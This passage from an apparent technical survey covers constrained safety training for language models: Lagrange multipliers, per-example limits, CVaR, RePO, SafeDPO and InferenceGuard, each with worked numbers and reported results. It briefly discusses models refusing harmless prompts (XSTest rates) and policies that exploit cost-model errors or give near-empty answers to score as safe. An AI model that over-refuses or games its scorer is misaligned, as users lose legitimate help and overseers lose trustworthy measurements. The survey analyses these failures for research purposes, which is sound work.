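Separate standardization was better at every model size. PPO did about as well on the largest model, so a team with the resources to train a value function could also avoid the problem by using PPO. Girgis and colleagues also warn that when there are several constraints, one that the policy can't meet may stall progress on the others. The refusal budget in *Safety as a Budget* weakened the harm budget in much the same way.

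### Diagnosing a run

To tell these faults apart, a team needs to measure the multiplier over time, the scorer's estimated cost, and the harm rate according to independent labels.

| Multiplier | Estimated cost | Judged harm | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settles below the cap | At budget | Near budget | The constraint works | Test on new prompts |
| Settles below the cap | At budget | Far from budget | Scorer bias | Calibrate on new labels |
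| Falls to zero | Below budget | Below budget | The limit is slack | None, or a tighter budget |
| Falls to zero | Below budget | Above budget | Scorer underestimates harm | Calibrate |
| Climbs or hits the cap | Above budget | Below budget | Scorer overestimates harm | Calibrate |
| Climbs | Above budget, falling | Above budget | Training is too short | Train longer |
| Climbs or hits the cap | Above budget, flat | Above budget | GRPO cancels the multiplier | Standardize reward and cost separately |
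| Climbs or hits the cap | Above budget, flat | Above budget | Another constraint opposes this one, or the budget is out of reach | Check the other multipliers, then loosen the budget |

The last two rows look identical in a log, but the team can tell them apart without further training by doubling $\lambda$ on a saved batch of scored responses and recomputing the advantages. If the advantages barely change, the multiplier isn't reaching the policy. The judged harm should be measured on responses to the training prompts, because a difference between training and test prompts can look like scorer bias.

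## Constraining each prompt or the worst share of responses

Even a well-calibrated multiplier that affects the policy's training puts the same weight on harm for every prompt, but some prompts need a much larger weight than others before a model stops answering them harmfully. A team can give each prompt or training example its own limit, or it can limit harm in the worst share of responses instead of average harm.

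### Why one multiplier suits few prompts

In the closed form from Chittepu and colleagues, the best policy for a prompt depends on that prompt's own rewards and costs, but all prompts share $\lambda$. Suppose two harmful prompts are equally common, $\beta$ is 1, and the reference policy gives a harmful answer half the time and a refusal the other half. The cost is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a refusal. On the easy prompt, both responses have the same reward. On the hard prompt, the harmful answer's reward is 4 higher. The harmful answer's share of the best policy's responses is $\sigma(\Delta r - \lambda)$, where $\Delta r$ is its extra reward over the refusal.

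| Limit | Multiplier, easy | Multiplier, hard | Harm, easy | Harm, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm ≤ 5% | 6.22 | 6.22 | 0.2% | 9.8% |
| Harm on each prompt ≤ 5% | 2.94 | 6.94 | 5% | 5% |
| One multiplier, strict enough for both | 6.94 | 6.94 | 0.1% | 5% |

The average limit reduces harm where doing so lowers the objective the least, so the easy prompt ends up far below the 5% limit and the hard one at almost twice that limit. Raising the shared multiplier to 6.94 brings the hard prompt within the limit, but it also moves the policy on the easy prompt further from the reference policy than necessary, with a KL divergence of 0.69 instead of 0.49. With separate multipliers, both prompts meet the limit without this extra divergence.

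### A multiplier for every training example

In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie and colleagues give each training example its own multiplier. They use supervised fine-tuning on fixed examples, with no sampled responses or learned reward. For the safety task, they pair harmful prompts with a written refusal $y_r$. The model must stay as close as possible to a helpful but unsafe reference model on benign instructions, subject to two limits:

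$$\pi(y_r \mid x) \ge \varepsilon_U \;\text{ for every harmful prompt}, \qquad \pi(y_r \mid x) \le \varepsilon_H \;\text{ for every benign prompt}$$

The second limit guards against needless refusals. For numerical stability, the team applies both limits to the average log-probability of the refusal's tokens. An average of −0.24 means a typical token probability of 79%, so a ten-token refusal has a total probability of about 9%. The limit doesn't control the other 91%, which could be differently worded refusals or harmful answers.

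Training uses the augmented Lagrangian described earlier, but applies it to each example's cost instead of the mean cost. If example $i$ exceeds its limit by $v_i$, its constraint gets the weight $\max(0, \lambda_i + \kappa v_i)$, and each visit to the example changes $\lambda_i$ by a step size times $v_i$. A negative $v_i$ means the example is below its limit, but this slack can't offset a violation on another example.

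Judging by the published settings, the multipliers probably had little effect in the safety task. Training used a $\kappa$ of 2,000 and a step size of 1, and visited each example ten times. If an example stayed 0.1 over its limit, the term $\kappa v_i$ would give it a weight of 200, while its multiplier would only reach about 1. The method was therefore close to a fixed quadratic penalty on each example's violation, and the paper doesn't compare the two on this task.

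### Charging for a looser limit

Some examples can't meet a strict limit without damaging the model elsewhere, and some have the wrong label. Their multipliers would keep rising. Hounie and colleagues let each limit loosen by an amount $u_i \ge 0$, at a charge:

$$\min_{\pi,\,u} \; \mathbb{E}[\ell_0] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[u^2] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell_i \le \varepsilon + u_i \;\text{ for every example}$$

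Here $\ell_0$ is the main training loss, $\ell_i$ is the constrained quantity and $\gamma$ sets the charge. (The paper writes it as $\beta$.) Loosening one limit slightly more costs $2\gamma u_i$ per unit and saves $\lambda_i$, so the best amount is

$$u_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{2\gamma}$$

Limits are loosened most for the examples where meeting them would hurt the objective most. In the ordinary Lagrangian, each example's multiplier $\lambda_i$ then changes in proportion to $v_i - \lambda_i/(2\gamma)$, where $v_i$ is the amount by which the example exceeds its original limit. If that amount stays at 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 10, the multiplier settles at 10 instead of growing forever. A linear penalty on the loosening, as in a soft-margin support vector machine, would instead cap every multiplier at the penalty per unit.

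For the augmented version, the formula in the paper's main text and the multiplier update in its appendix both divide the shrinking term by an extra factor of $\gamma$. The proof in the appendix is therefore a better starting point for an implementation.

### Results on harmful prompts

The team trained a Llama-7B model on about 12,000 harmful prompts about violence, financial crime and privacy violations. On test data, violations in the worst 5% of cases averaged 0.09 with a limit on each example, 0.31 with an average limit and 0.32 with a fixed penalty. The Safe RLHF project's cost model also judged sampled responses to a separate set of prompts:

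| Training | Judged harmless | KL on benign instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty of 5 | 71% ± 9 | 1.9 |
| Average limit of −0.32 | 53% ± 10 | 0.37 |
| Average limit of −0.24 | 78% ± 30 | 5 |
| Limit on each example | 96% ± 2 | 0.2 |
| Relaxed limits, $\gamma = 20$ | 77% ± 2 | 0.12 |
| Relaxed limits, $\gamma = 10$ | 60% ± 1 | 0.09 |

At the same threshold, a limit on every example is stricter than a limit on the average, so the best model that meets it can't be closer to the reference than the best model that meets the average limit. The lower KL divergence in the fourth row must therefore come from training that gets nearer to its optimum, from better behavior on new prompts, or from different thresholds.

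The spread of ±30 points suggests that training with the stricter average limit was unreliable. In the appendix, one model trained with that limit was 96.4% harmless at a KL divergence of 0.17, while a model trained with a limit on each example was 96.6% harmless at 0.15. GPT-5.1 preferred their answers to the starting model's 41.2% and 45.0% of the time, respectively. An average limit can therefore come close to the results of a limit on each example on a good run, and the clearest benefit of limiting each example here is consistency.

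Nobody has shown that these results carry over to reinforcement learning, where each visit to a prompt gives only a few noisy costs. The GRPO runs in *Safety as a Budget* visited each prompt only about twice, so a separate multiplier for each prompt would have had two updates, each based on four responses. If 5% of the responses to a prompt are harmful, a sample of four will include no harmful ones 81% of the time.

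### Why tightening the average can leave the tail

The strongest evidence for separate limits comes from a task unrelated to harm. Hounie and colleagues trained a model to rank ten passages for a search query, with a preference for short passages. The constraint was that the correct passage's score had to exceed every wrong passage's score by a margin. In this table, positive violations mean the limit is broken, and a lower length loss is better:

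| Training | Mean violation | Worst 5% | Length loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average margin of 50 | −59 | 112 | 1.7 |
| Average margin of 75 | −91 | 138 | 9.1 |
| Average margin of 100 | −155 | 145 | 40.3 |
| Fixed penalty of 0.1 | −74 | 224 | 2.4 |
| Fixed penalty of 1 | −162 | 112 | 43.6 |
| Fixed penalty of 10 | −185 | 21 | 81.5 |
| Margin of 3 on each example | −3.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

Doubling the required average margin lowered the mean violation by almost 100 points, but the worst cases got slightly worse. As with safety compensation, the model could meet a stricter average by widening its margins on queries it already ranked correctly, because scores have no upper limit.

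Raising the fixed penalty to 1 also left a long tail. Raising it to 10 shortened the tail, contrary to the paper's statement that larger penalties don't reduce large violations. But the tail was still 14 times as large as with separate limits, and the length loss was about 60 times as large.

The separate multipliers mattered here. Without the quadratic term, the best run still had an average violation of only 3.5 in the worst 5%, compared with 2.5 with it. The study doesn't test an average that counts well-satisfied examples as zero, which would also prevent them from offsetting violations.

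Using one multiplier can also reduce some kinds of mistakes more than others. The team trained Llama-3.2-1B to decide whether to call a software tool, ask a follow-up question or say it can't answer. With average limits, its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was 87 for recognizing requests it couldn't answer, but only 60 for follow-up questions. With separate limits, the scores were 79 and 77.

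### Averaging the worst costs

A CVaR constraint limits the mean cost of the worst responses without a multiplier for each example. Suppose that of ten responses, eight have a cost of −6, one has a cost of +2 and one has a cost of +12. The mean cost is −3.4, which meets an average limit of 0. The worst 20% are the last two, and their mean cost of 7 exceeds a CVaR limit of 0.

Training can also compute CVaR without sorting the costs, by using

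$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(c) = \min_\eta \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(c - \eta,\, 0)\big] \right\}$$

In the example, $\eta = 2$ gives $2 + (0.1 \times 10)/0.2 = 7$, which is the minimum, while $\eta = 5$ gives 8.5. The minimizing $\eta$ is the threshold at which the worst share of responses begins. For a fixed $\eta$, the formula is an ordinary average over all responses, which reinforcement learning can estimate from samples.

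Methods differ in which responses they pool before taking the tail. Consider 100 equally common prompts, where a harmful response costs 12 and a safe one costs −6:

| Policy | Harm rate | Worst 10% of all responses | Worst 10% on each prompt, then averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always harmful on 10 prompts, never on the rest | 10% | 12 | −4.2 |
| Harmful 10% of the time on every prompt | 10% | 12 | 12 |

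Pooling all the responses gives both policies the same score. Taking the tail on each prompt and then averaging over prompts makes the first policy look much better, even though it always answers ten prompts harmfully, because the prompts it answers safely offset those ten. To prevent this, the limit must hold for each prompt separately.

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) describes an early use of CVaR for language models. The method uses a single reward model and maximizes the average score of the worst share of responses, without setting a limit.

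In each batch, the algorithm keeps only the responses that score below a cutoff and makes each less likely in proportion to how far below the cutoff it scores. Each batch contains many prompts, so these low-scoring responses are selected across all prompts together. Training starts with whole batches and gradually narrows to the low-scoring responses, because a model trained only on failures at the start has few good responses to learn from.

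Chaudhary and colleagues tested risk-averse training on GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, which had to continue movie reviews positively and online comments without toxicity. The improvement over ordinary RLHF was largest on the most negative prompts. For one hostile review with a sentiment score of −2.99, the continuation scored −1.50 after ordinary RLHF and +0.69 after risk-averse training.

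### Comparing whole cost distributions

The dominance method in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, called RAD, does set a constraint. It pools the costs of all responses to all prompts and compares them with the reference policy's costs:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\, \max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q),\; 0\big)\, dq \;\ge\; 10$$

A share $q$ of responses have a cost of at most $Q(q)$, and $w$ sets how much each part of the cost distribution counts. A constant $w$ treats all parts equally. Putting all the weight on $q$ between 0.9 and 1 gives a version based on the CVaR of the worst 10%.

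The constraint is weaker than stochastic dominance because it counts only the parts of the distribution that improved. Suppose training reduces the lower half of the costs by 20 and raises the highest tenth by 50. With constant weights, the left side is 10 and the constraint holds, even though the worst responses became much worse.

The mean cost in this example falls by only 5, so the policy would fail a requirement to lower the mean by 10. Any policy that meets that requirement also satisfies RAD's constraint with constant weights, so RAD's constraint is the looser of the two. The paper's guarantee therefore holds in full only if no part of the distribution gets worse. According to the paper, such worsening typically approaches zero near the end of training.

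To estimate the constraint, RAD samples two responses per prompt, gathers the costs from all processors and matches their quantiles with those of the reference policy's costs. It smooths the matching to get a usable gradient. Each response gets a bonus for every quantile that its cost does not exceed, with larger bonuses for quantiles that matter more to the constraint.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B and three seeds. The cost model classified 97% of responses as safe with the CVaR weights, 93% with Safe RLHF and 92% with constant weights. Three weightings that increase smoothly toward the tail reached 96%.

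The CVaR version had a higher mean cost than Safe RLHF but a better tail, so it gave fewer unsafe responses. It was also less helpful than Safe RLHF according to the reward model, while the three smooth weightings were about as helpful.

The advantage was smaller on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR model less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts and more harmful on 24.9%, though these figures varied by 7 to 8 points between seeds. An exponential weighting did better, at 28.0% and 19.9%. The Safe RLHF models were trained with PPO and the RAD models with a simpler algorithm that has no value function, so the constraint may not explain the whole difference.

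### Choosing the worst share after training

A model trained with a fixed $\alpha$ has one degree of caution. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train a single model that takes $\alpha$ as an input, so an operator can change $\alpha$ without retraining. Like Chaudhary and colleagues, they maximize the score of the worst share of responses and set no threshold on harm. They score the worst share of responses to each prompt and then average over prompts, so the average can be good even if a few prompts always get harmful answers.

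A second network predicts the cutoff $\eta(x, \alpha)$ for each prompt. In terms of scores, where low is bad, its training signal is

$$1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbf{1}\{G \le \eta\}$$

where $G$ is a response's reward minus its KL penalty, and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. At $\alpha = 0.2$, a response above the cutoff pushes it up by 1 and a response below pushes it down by 4. The cutoff therefore settles where 20% of responses fall below it. Because the network learns from all prompts, it doesn't need a large sample from each one.

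The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model, trained at five values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9. This table shows the average harmlessness score of the worst share on a safety task, at values of $\alpha$ that the models had not trained on:

| Model | Worst 20% | Worst 40% | Worst 60% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 |
| Trained only at $\alpha = 0.1$ | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
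| Trained only at $\alpha = 0.9$ | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Adjustable $\alpha$ | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

The adjustable model did about as well as separate models trained for each level, but the model trained only for the worst 10% did almost as well at every level, with gaps well within the variation between seeds. The task's only goal was to reduce harm, so extra caution had no visible downside. A better test of the adjustable setting would also measure how much helpfulness the model loses as $\alpha$ falls.

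Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't solve how to choose $\alpha$ for a particular use. They also warn that someone could raise $\alpha$ to make a model less careful, and recommend restricting users to a tested range in high-stakes settings.

### Noise, wrong labels and new prompts

Tail estimates need more data than averages. In the earlier example, the mean cost of 128 responses had a standard error of about 0.9. If those costs are normally distributed, the standard error for the mean of the worst 5% is about 2.2, and matching the precision of the overall mean would take about six times as many responses. With the same 128 responses, a safety margin like the one Chittepu and colleagues use in HC-RLHF would have to be about 2.5 times as wide. Rare, extreme costs would make the estimate even less precise.

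Estimating a separate tail for each prompt is harder. With four responses to a prompt, the natural estimate of the average cost of the worst 10% is the highest of the four costs. If costs are normally distributed, this estimate is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. The true value is 1.75 above, so the estimate makes the tail look safer than it is.

Training on only the worst 5% of sampled responses discards the other 95%. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes this as a central difficulty for CVaR methods. Its method samples low-scoring responses more often so that training includes more of the rare failures.

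A million multipliers, at four bytes each, take up only 4 megabytes of memory. In the ranking task, an epoch took about as long with separate multipliers as with a single one.

Wrong labels are a bigger problem. If annotators mark a harmless question as dangerous, a limit on every example forces the model to refuse it, however many correct examples the data contains. Hounie and colleagues avoided much of this problem by keeping only examples with more than two annotators who all agreed, so their safety results don't show how well the method works with noisy labels.

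Loosening the limits reduces the influence of wrong labels, but it also relaxes them for truly harmful prompts that the model has trouble refusing, because both have large multipliers. A team could review the examples with the largest multipliers by hand before deciding which limits to loosen.

CVaR is vulnerable to scoring errors for the same reason. If 2% of responses are harmful and the cost model gives equally high costs to another 2% that are harmless, half of the 4% with the highest costs are scored wrongly.

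Separate limits on training examples also give no guarantee for new prompts. When Hounie and colleagues first trained on the PKU-SafeRLHF data, the constrained quantities improved on the training examples but hardly changed on the test examples. They switched to the filtered data after seeing this.

Storing a separate multiplier for each example also helps little when training rarely repeats a prompt. Researchers in other areas of reinforcement learning have trained a network to predict the multiplier from the agent's current state, as in *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021). For a language model, such a network could set a prompt's multiplier the first time that prompt appears in training.

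However, these networks are hard to train. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the usual multiplier update makes them oscillate severely, probably because each update also changes the multipliers of other states. To prevent this, it adds a quadratic penalty and trains the network by regression toward a target multiplier. In its experiments, which did not involve language models, this stabilized training and improved both safety and reward.

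## Training for a limit on every response

A limit on each prompt or on the worst share of responses still allows some harmful ones. A few methods aim to allow none. Rectified policy optimization (RePO) penalizes every harmful response during reinforcement learning. SafeDPO changes the preference data so that a harmful response is never preferred to a safe one. InferenceGuard leaves the model unchanged and searches for a safe response each time the model answers.

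### How RePO updates the policy

RePO samples and scores responses as Safe RLHF does, using two value networks to compute a reward advantage $A^r$ and a cost advantage $A^c$. Peng and colleagues then split the batch by the sign of the cost. Leaving out PPO's clipping, the update makes each response more or less likely in proportion to

$$w(x,y) = \begin{cases} A^r & \text{if } c(x,y) \le 0 \\[1ex] \dfrac{A^r - \lambda A^c}{1+\lambda} & \text{if } c(x,y) > 0 \end{cases}$$

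Only the reward matters for a safe response, so the policy gains nothing by turning a safe answer into an even safer refusal. For a harmful response, cost has 94% of the weight at $\lambda = 15$. After each policy update, the penalty rises by the step size $\alpha$ times the batch's average rectified cost:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \min\big(\lambda_{\max},\; \lambda + \alpha\,\overline{c^+}\big)$$

Rectified costs are never negative, so $\lambda$ never falls. Peng and colleagues therefore call it a penalty instead of a Lagrange multiplier.

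RePO splits the batch by cost because the cost advantage only compares a response with the average for its prompt. A harmful response has a negative cost advantage if the alternatives are worse, so the sign of the advantage doesn't show whether a response is safe.

The split can make harmful responses more common on prompts where most responses are already harmful. Suppose a share $p$ of the responses to prompt B are harmful and the value networks are accurate. The safe response has a below-average reward, so its weight is $-2p$, and the update makes it less likely. The harmful response's weight at $\lambda = 15$ is about $-6.4(1-p)$. The harmful share falls only if this weight is larger in magnitude than the safe response's, which requires $p$ to be below 76%. Above that threshold, the harmful share rises. An infinite penalty would raise the threshold only to 78%.

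This calculation ignores the KL penalty and the supervised term in the loss. Peng and colleagues also multiplied the reward term by 0.1 when training Alpaca-7B, which moves the turning point to 97%. A team could remove the problem by computing the advantage from the rectified cost and applying it to safe responses too. Training would then reinforce safe responses for their below-average cost.

### Why the cap matters

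The dual function for prompt B showed that no finite penalty on the rectified cost removes all harm. Without a cap, the penalty in the exact problem would therefore grow to infinity.

On prompt B, the best policy for a given penalty $\lambda$ answers harmfully with probability $\sigma(2 - 5\lambda)$, which is 4.7% at a penalty of 1 and 0.03% at a penalty of 2. As harm becomes rarer, the penalty rises more slowly. If the policy were always the best one for the current penalty and $\alpha$ were 0.1, $\lambda$ would take about 1,200 updates to go from 1 to 2 and another 176,000 to reach 3. The amount of harm remaining would then depend on how long training ran.

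A real policy takes time to adjust, so the penalty weight $\lambda$ can reach its cap early. Alpaca-7B's mean cost on the test prompts was 6.24 before training, and its mean rectified cost must have been at least as high. With the published step size of 0.1, a policy that stayed that harmful would push $\lambda$ from 1 to its cap of 15 within 23 updates. After that, RePO trains with a fixed penalty weight, which the team must again choose itself.

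Peng and colleagues added the cap because the penalty grew so quickly that it was hard to control. They argue that the cap's value doesn't affect the optimum as long as the policy is safe on every response. That is correct, but the cap does matter when the policy still produces some harmful responses.

Mild harms are the most likely to remain, because a rectified penalty is proportional to cost. At $\lambda = 15$, a response with a cost of 0.1 loses only 1.5 reward points, so the policy should still prefer it if its reward is 2 points higher than that of any safe alternative. In the Alpaca-7B run, scaling the reward by 0.1 raised the effective cap on $\lambda$ to 150, so the extra reward could outweigh the penalty only for responses with costs very close to zero. For Llama 3.2-3B, with a cap of 80 and a reward scale of 0.05, the effective cap was 1,600.

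With a flat charge for every harmful response, the necessary penalty is easy to calculate. Kim and colleagues prove that the best policy keeps the harmful share at or below $\epsilon$ on every prompt if the charge is at least

$$C_\epsilon = (r_{\max} - r_{\min}) + \beta \log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} + \beta \log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest probability that the reference policy gives to safe responses on any prompt. If rewards range from −10 to 10, $\beta$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 1%, a charge of 21.2 is enough for a harm rate of one in a thousand. Reducing the rate to one in a million takes only 0.7 more. These numbers describe the best possible policy, which training may not reach.

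### RePO's results

Peng and colleagues presented RePO at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Their preprint compares it with Safe RLHF and with stepwise alignment, the DPO-based method from Wachi and colleagues:

| Model and training | Mean cost | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4o | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
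| Stepwise alignment | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% | −0.19 |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, before training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | |
| Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Stepwise alignment | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% | +2.90 |
| RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

The Alpaca-7B results fit the argument for rectification well. After training, RePO and Safe RLHF had similar mean costs, but Safe RLHF produced more than twice as many unsafe responses.

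The cost model used to rate the responses also supplied the training signal, so it may overrate a policy that learned to exploit its mistakes. GPT-4o, which played no part in training, also rated responses to 100 prompts from the same dataset and 418 from four other sets of harmful or misleading requests. On the 100 prompts from the same dataset, it rated 94% of RePO's Alpaca-7B responses safe, compared with 81% of Safe RLHF's, so RePO's lead doesn't depend on the cost model's ratings.

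The gain in helpfulness is less certain because the reward model that measured it had also guided training. Kim and colleagues show how misleading this can be. When they scored their own Safe RLHF model with the same public reward model that Peng and colleagues used, it got 10 out of 10 for helpfulness and SafeDPO got 1.3. Safe RLHF's advantage disappeared with other judges. GPT-4o did prefer RePO's answers to the original Alpaca-7B's by 68% to 8%, but it was instructed to put harmlessness first.

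The other weakness is the choice of baselines. For Alpaca-7B, Peng and colleagues compared RePO with models that other teams had released, so the training data, settings and amount of training may all have differed. They trained the Llama baselines themselves and used the same reward and cost models for Safe RLHF as for RePO, but RePO's policy learning rate was two and a half times as high. The Safe RLHF model also had a much higher mean cost, so it may have learned less. On the 100 familiar prompts, GPT-4o preferred each of the two Llama models 42% of the time.

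The best-controlled evidence comes from separate Alpaca-7B runs, which Peng and colleagues repeated with five seeds on each of three training sets. In these runs, Safe RLHF left about a third of each batch unsafe, while RePO left only a few unsafe responses. The runs show that penalizing each violation reduces harm on the training prompts, as measured by the training cost model. A matched test on new prompts, with an independent judge, would show how much of the difference in the table comes from rectification.

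### SafeDPO

SafeDPO needs no penalty schedule. Kim and colleagues look for preference data that would lead DPO directly to the best policy under the per-response limit, without relaxing that limit to an average.

Under the per-response limit, a safe response always beats a harmful one. SafeDPO therefore goes through the existing preference pairs and uses the safety labels to change them:

| Preferred response | Other response | What SafeDPO does |
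|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe or harmful | Keeps the pair |
| Harmful | Safe | Swaps the two |
| Harmful | Harmful | Discards the pair |

The method's last step is to run ordinary DPO on the new pairs. It needs no reward model, cost model or newly sampled responses. The model still learns which answer is more helpful from pairs in which both responses are safe.

An optional margin $\Delta$ strengthens the comparison between safe and harmful responses. Let $y_s$ be the safe response and $y_h$ the harmful one. The loss for such a pair is

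$$-\log \sigma(g - \Delta), \qquad g = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_s \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_h \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x)}$$

Training lowers the loss by widening the gap $g$. Kim and colleagues prove that the margin doesn't change the best policy, which already gives harmful responses zero probability. The margin only changes how strongly training pushes the model toward that policy.

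The proofs assume that rewards are bounded and that every prompt has at least probability $\delta$ of a safe response. Kim and colleagues consider the second assumption mild because a safe refusal is always available. A refusal makes the limit feasible if the safety labels count it as safe, but the data must also include safe responses for the model to learn from. If 88% of the responses to a prompt are harmful and responses are paired at random, 77% of the pairs contain two harmful responses. SafeDPO discards those pairs, so it learns least from the prompts that most often produce harmful responses.

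Kim and colleagues trained on about 27,000 pairs from the Safe RLHF project, with $\Delta = 10$. A cost model not used in training judged 97% of SafeDPO's responses safe, and GPT-4 judged all of them safe. Across models from 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters, between 95.5% and 97.9% of responses were safe.

Swapping the pairs was essential, as training that instead removed pairs with a harmful preferred response produced 50.5% safe responses. Ordinary DPO on harmlessness rankings produced 77% safe responses, or 94% with a margin of 10, but those models were less helpful than the SafeDPO model.

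Human raters found a much smaller advantage over Safe RLHF. Five people judged two responses from each model to 100 questions:

| Model | Safe | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 43.0% | 86.8% |
| Safe RLHF | 93.2% | 49.7% |
| SafeDPO | 94.3% | 49.9% |

With so few questions, a gap of about one point in safety could easily be due to chance. The raters ignored safety when they judged helpfulness, so a detailed answer to a harmful question counted as helpful. This explains much of the drop from 87% to 50%. SafeDPO's clearest advantage is therefore its much simpler procedure, which achieves about the same result as Safe RLHF.

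### Tracking the safety budget while generating

Both methods so far change the model's probabilities, but neither can make a harmful response impossible. A search over candidate responses can rule one out, because it can reject any candidate. InferenceGuard, which Ji and colleagues built, gives each response a safety budget and rejects those that exceed it.

The system adds the remaining budget to the state. Leaving out a discount factor, the budget $z$ changes with each token's cost:

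$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t - c_t$$

If the limit on a response's total harm score is 10 and its first two passages score 3 and 5, the rest of the response can add at most 2. The system should then reject a continuation that scores 4, however helpful it is.

The proof of almost-sure safety relies on the infinite penalty for exhausting the budget. A policy with a positive probability of exhausting the budget has an infinite expected penalty, so a policy with a finite expected penalty must stay within the budget with probability one. The theorem assumes that such a policy exists and that the system finds the best one. It also defines safety by the scorer's costs, so harmful text with a low score counts as safe.

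The working system searches in blocks of 32 tokens. With 128 candidates, it keeps the best 32 after each block and extends them. When the cost model can score only finished responses, a small network uses the language model's internal state to predict whether a candidate will finish within the budget. If no candidate in a block looks safe, the system searches once more, avoiding the tokens that failed. If that also fails, it continues with the candidates it has, so the guarantee no longer holds in practice. A team could preserve the guarantee by returning a fixed refusal instead, as long as the scorer gives the refusal a cost within the budget.

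Ji and colleagues compared InferenceGuard with beam search, which also extends several candidates in parallel. One version of beam search ranked candidates by reward minus 5 times the cost, and the other tracked the budget:

| Starting model and method | Mean reward | Mean cost | Within budget | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, no search | 6.15 | 1.33 | 29.5% | 1.1 |
| Beam search, fixed multiplier | 6.69 | −1.28 | 52.4% | 60 |
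| Beam search, tracked budget | 8.69 | 0.55 | 61.8% | 82 |
| InferenceGuard | 6.81 | −1.01 | 91.0% | 71 |
| Beaver-7B-v3, no search | 5.83 | −2.89 | 75.9% | 1.2 |
| Beam search, fixed multiplier | 8.63 | −4.21 | 87.4% | 64 |
| Beam search, tracked budget | 10.31 | −2.94 | 97.4% | 39 |
| InferenceGuard | 10.27 | −2.94 | 100% | 39 |

On both starting models, the fixed multiplier gave the lowest mean cost of the three searches but the most responses over budget. According to Ji and colleagues, it made already safe answers safer, which limited the reward. On Beaver-7B-v3, InferenceGuard hardly changed the mean cost but eliminated the remaining violations.

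The guarantee assumes that costs are never negative, but the mean costs are negative, so it may not apply here. Unless the system set negative costs to zero before updating the budget, harmless text could offset an earlier harmful passage. The same cost model guided the search and judged the results, so the 100% figure reflects only that model's scores. No independent judge measured how many of those responses were harmful.

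The search also makes each response take 30 to 65 times as long. That may be acceptable for a few high-risk requests, but searching on every message would use a lot of computing time.

### What scorer errors do to a strict limit

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that per-response limits are brittle. A single scoring error can matter more under such a limit than under an average one, because wrongly scoring a good answer as harmful rules it out entirely. The limit also has no effect on a harmful answer that the scorer marks as safe.

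Missed harms can add up on difficult prompts. Suppose a share $h$ of the unconstrained policy's responses are harmful, and the scorer misses a share $m$ of the harmful responses and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the safe ones. After removing everything the scorer flags, the harmful share is

$$\frac{h\,m}{h\,m + (1-h)(1-f)}$$

If both of the scorer's error rates are 5%, a prompt where half the responses are harmful ends up with 5% harmful responses, and one where 88% are harmful ends up with 28%. A scorer that is right 95% of the time can therefore leave many harmful responses on prompts where the most rewarded answers are harmful.

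In practice, a wrong score or label does less damage under these methods than under the exact limit. RePO penalizes a false alarm in proportion to its score, so a good answer with a cost of +0.1 receives only a small penalty. SafeDPO averages its loss over many pairs, so correct labels on similar prompts can outweigh a wrong one. InferenceGuard may reject a good candidate, but it usually has others to choose from. A team can also set the threshold below zero, which catches more harmful answers but rejects more good ones.

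Training for a per-response limit doesn't help if the scorer rewards useless text. One baseline in the InferenceGuard tests picked each token using the cost model and kept 98.4% of Beaver-7B-v3's responses within budget, but its average reward was 0.01, compared with 5.83 for ordinary sampling. Ji and colleagues explain that such methods stayed safe mainly by giving very short answers.

### Refusing harmless questions

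Kim and colleagues tested for needless refusals with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. Some of the harmless prompts only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill someone in a video game. GPT-5.1 judged the responses:

| Training | Safe on harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO for helpfulness | 14.5% | 0% |
| DPO for harmlessness | 81.5% | 4.0% |
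| Safe RLHF | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| Stepwise alignment | 86.0% | 2.4% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

The model trained with SafeDPO gave 31 fewer harmful answers and 23 more needless refusals than the one trained with Safe RLHF. Whether that result is better overall depends on how much harm the harmful answers could have caused.

Kim and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to the strict limit, but when every response to a prompt is safe, the ideal policy under that limit is the same as ordinary RLHF's. It would therefore not refuse harmless questions more often. The extra refusals must come from imperfect labels or from a network that can't tell harmless questions from harmful ones that sound similar. More training pairs with harmless questions that sound harmful would probably help, since SafeDPO keeps the helpfulness ranking when both answers are safe.

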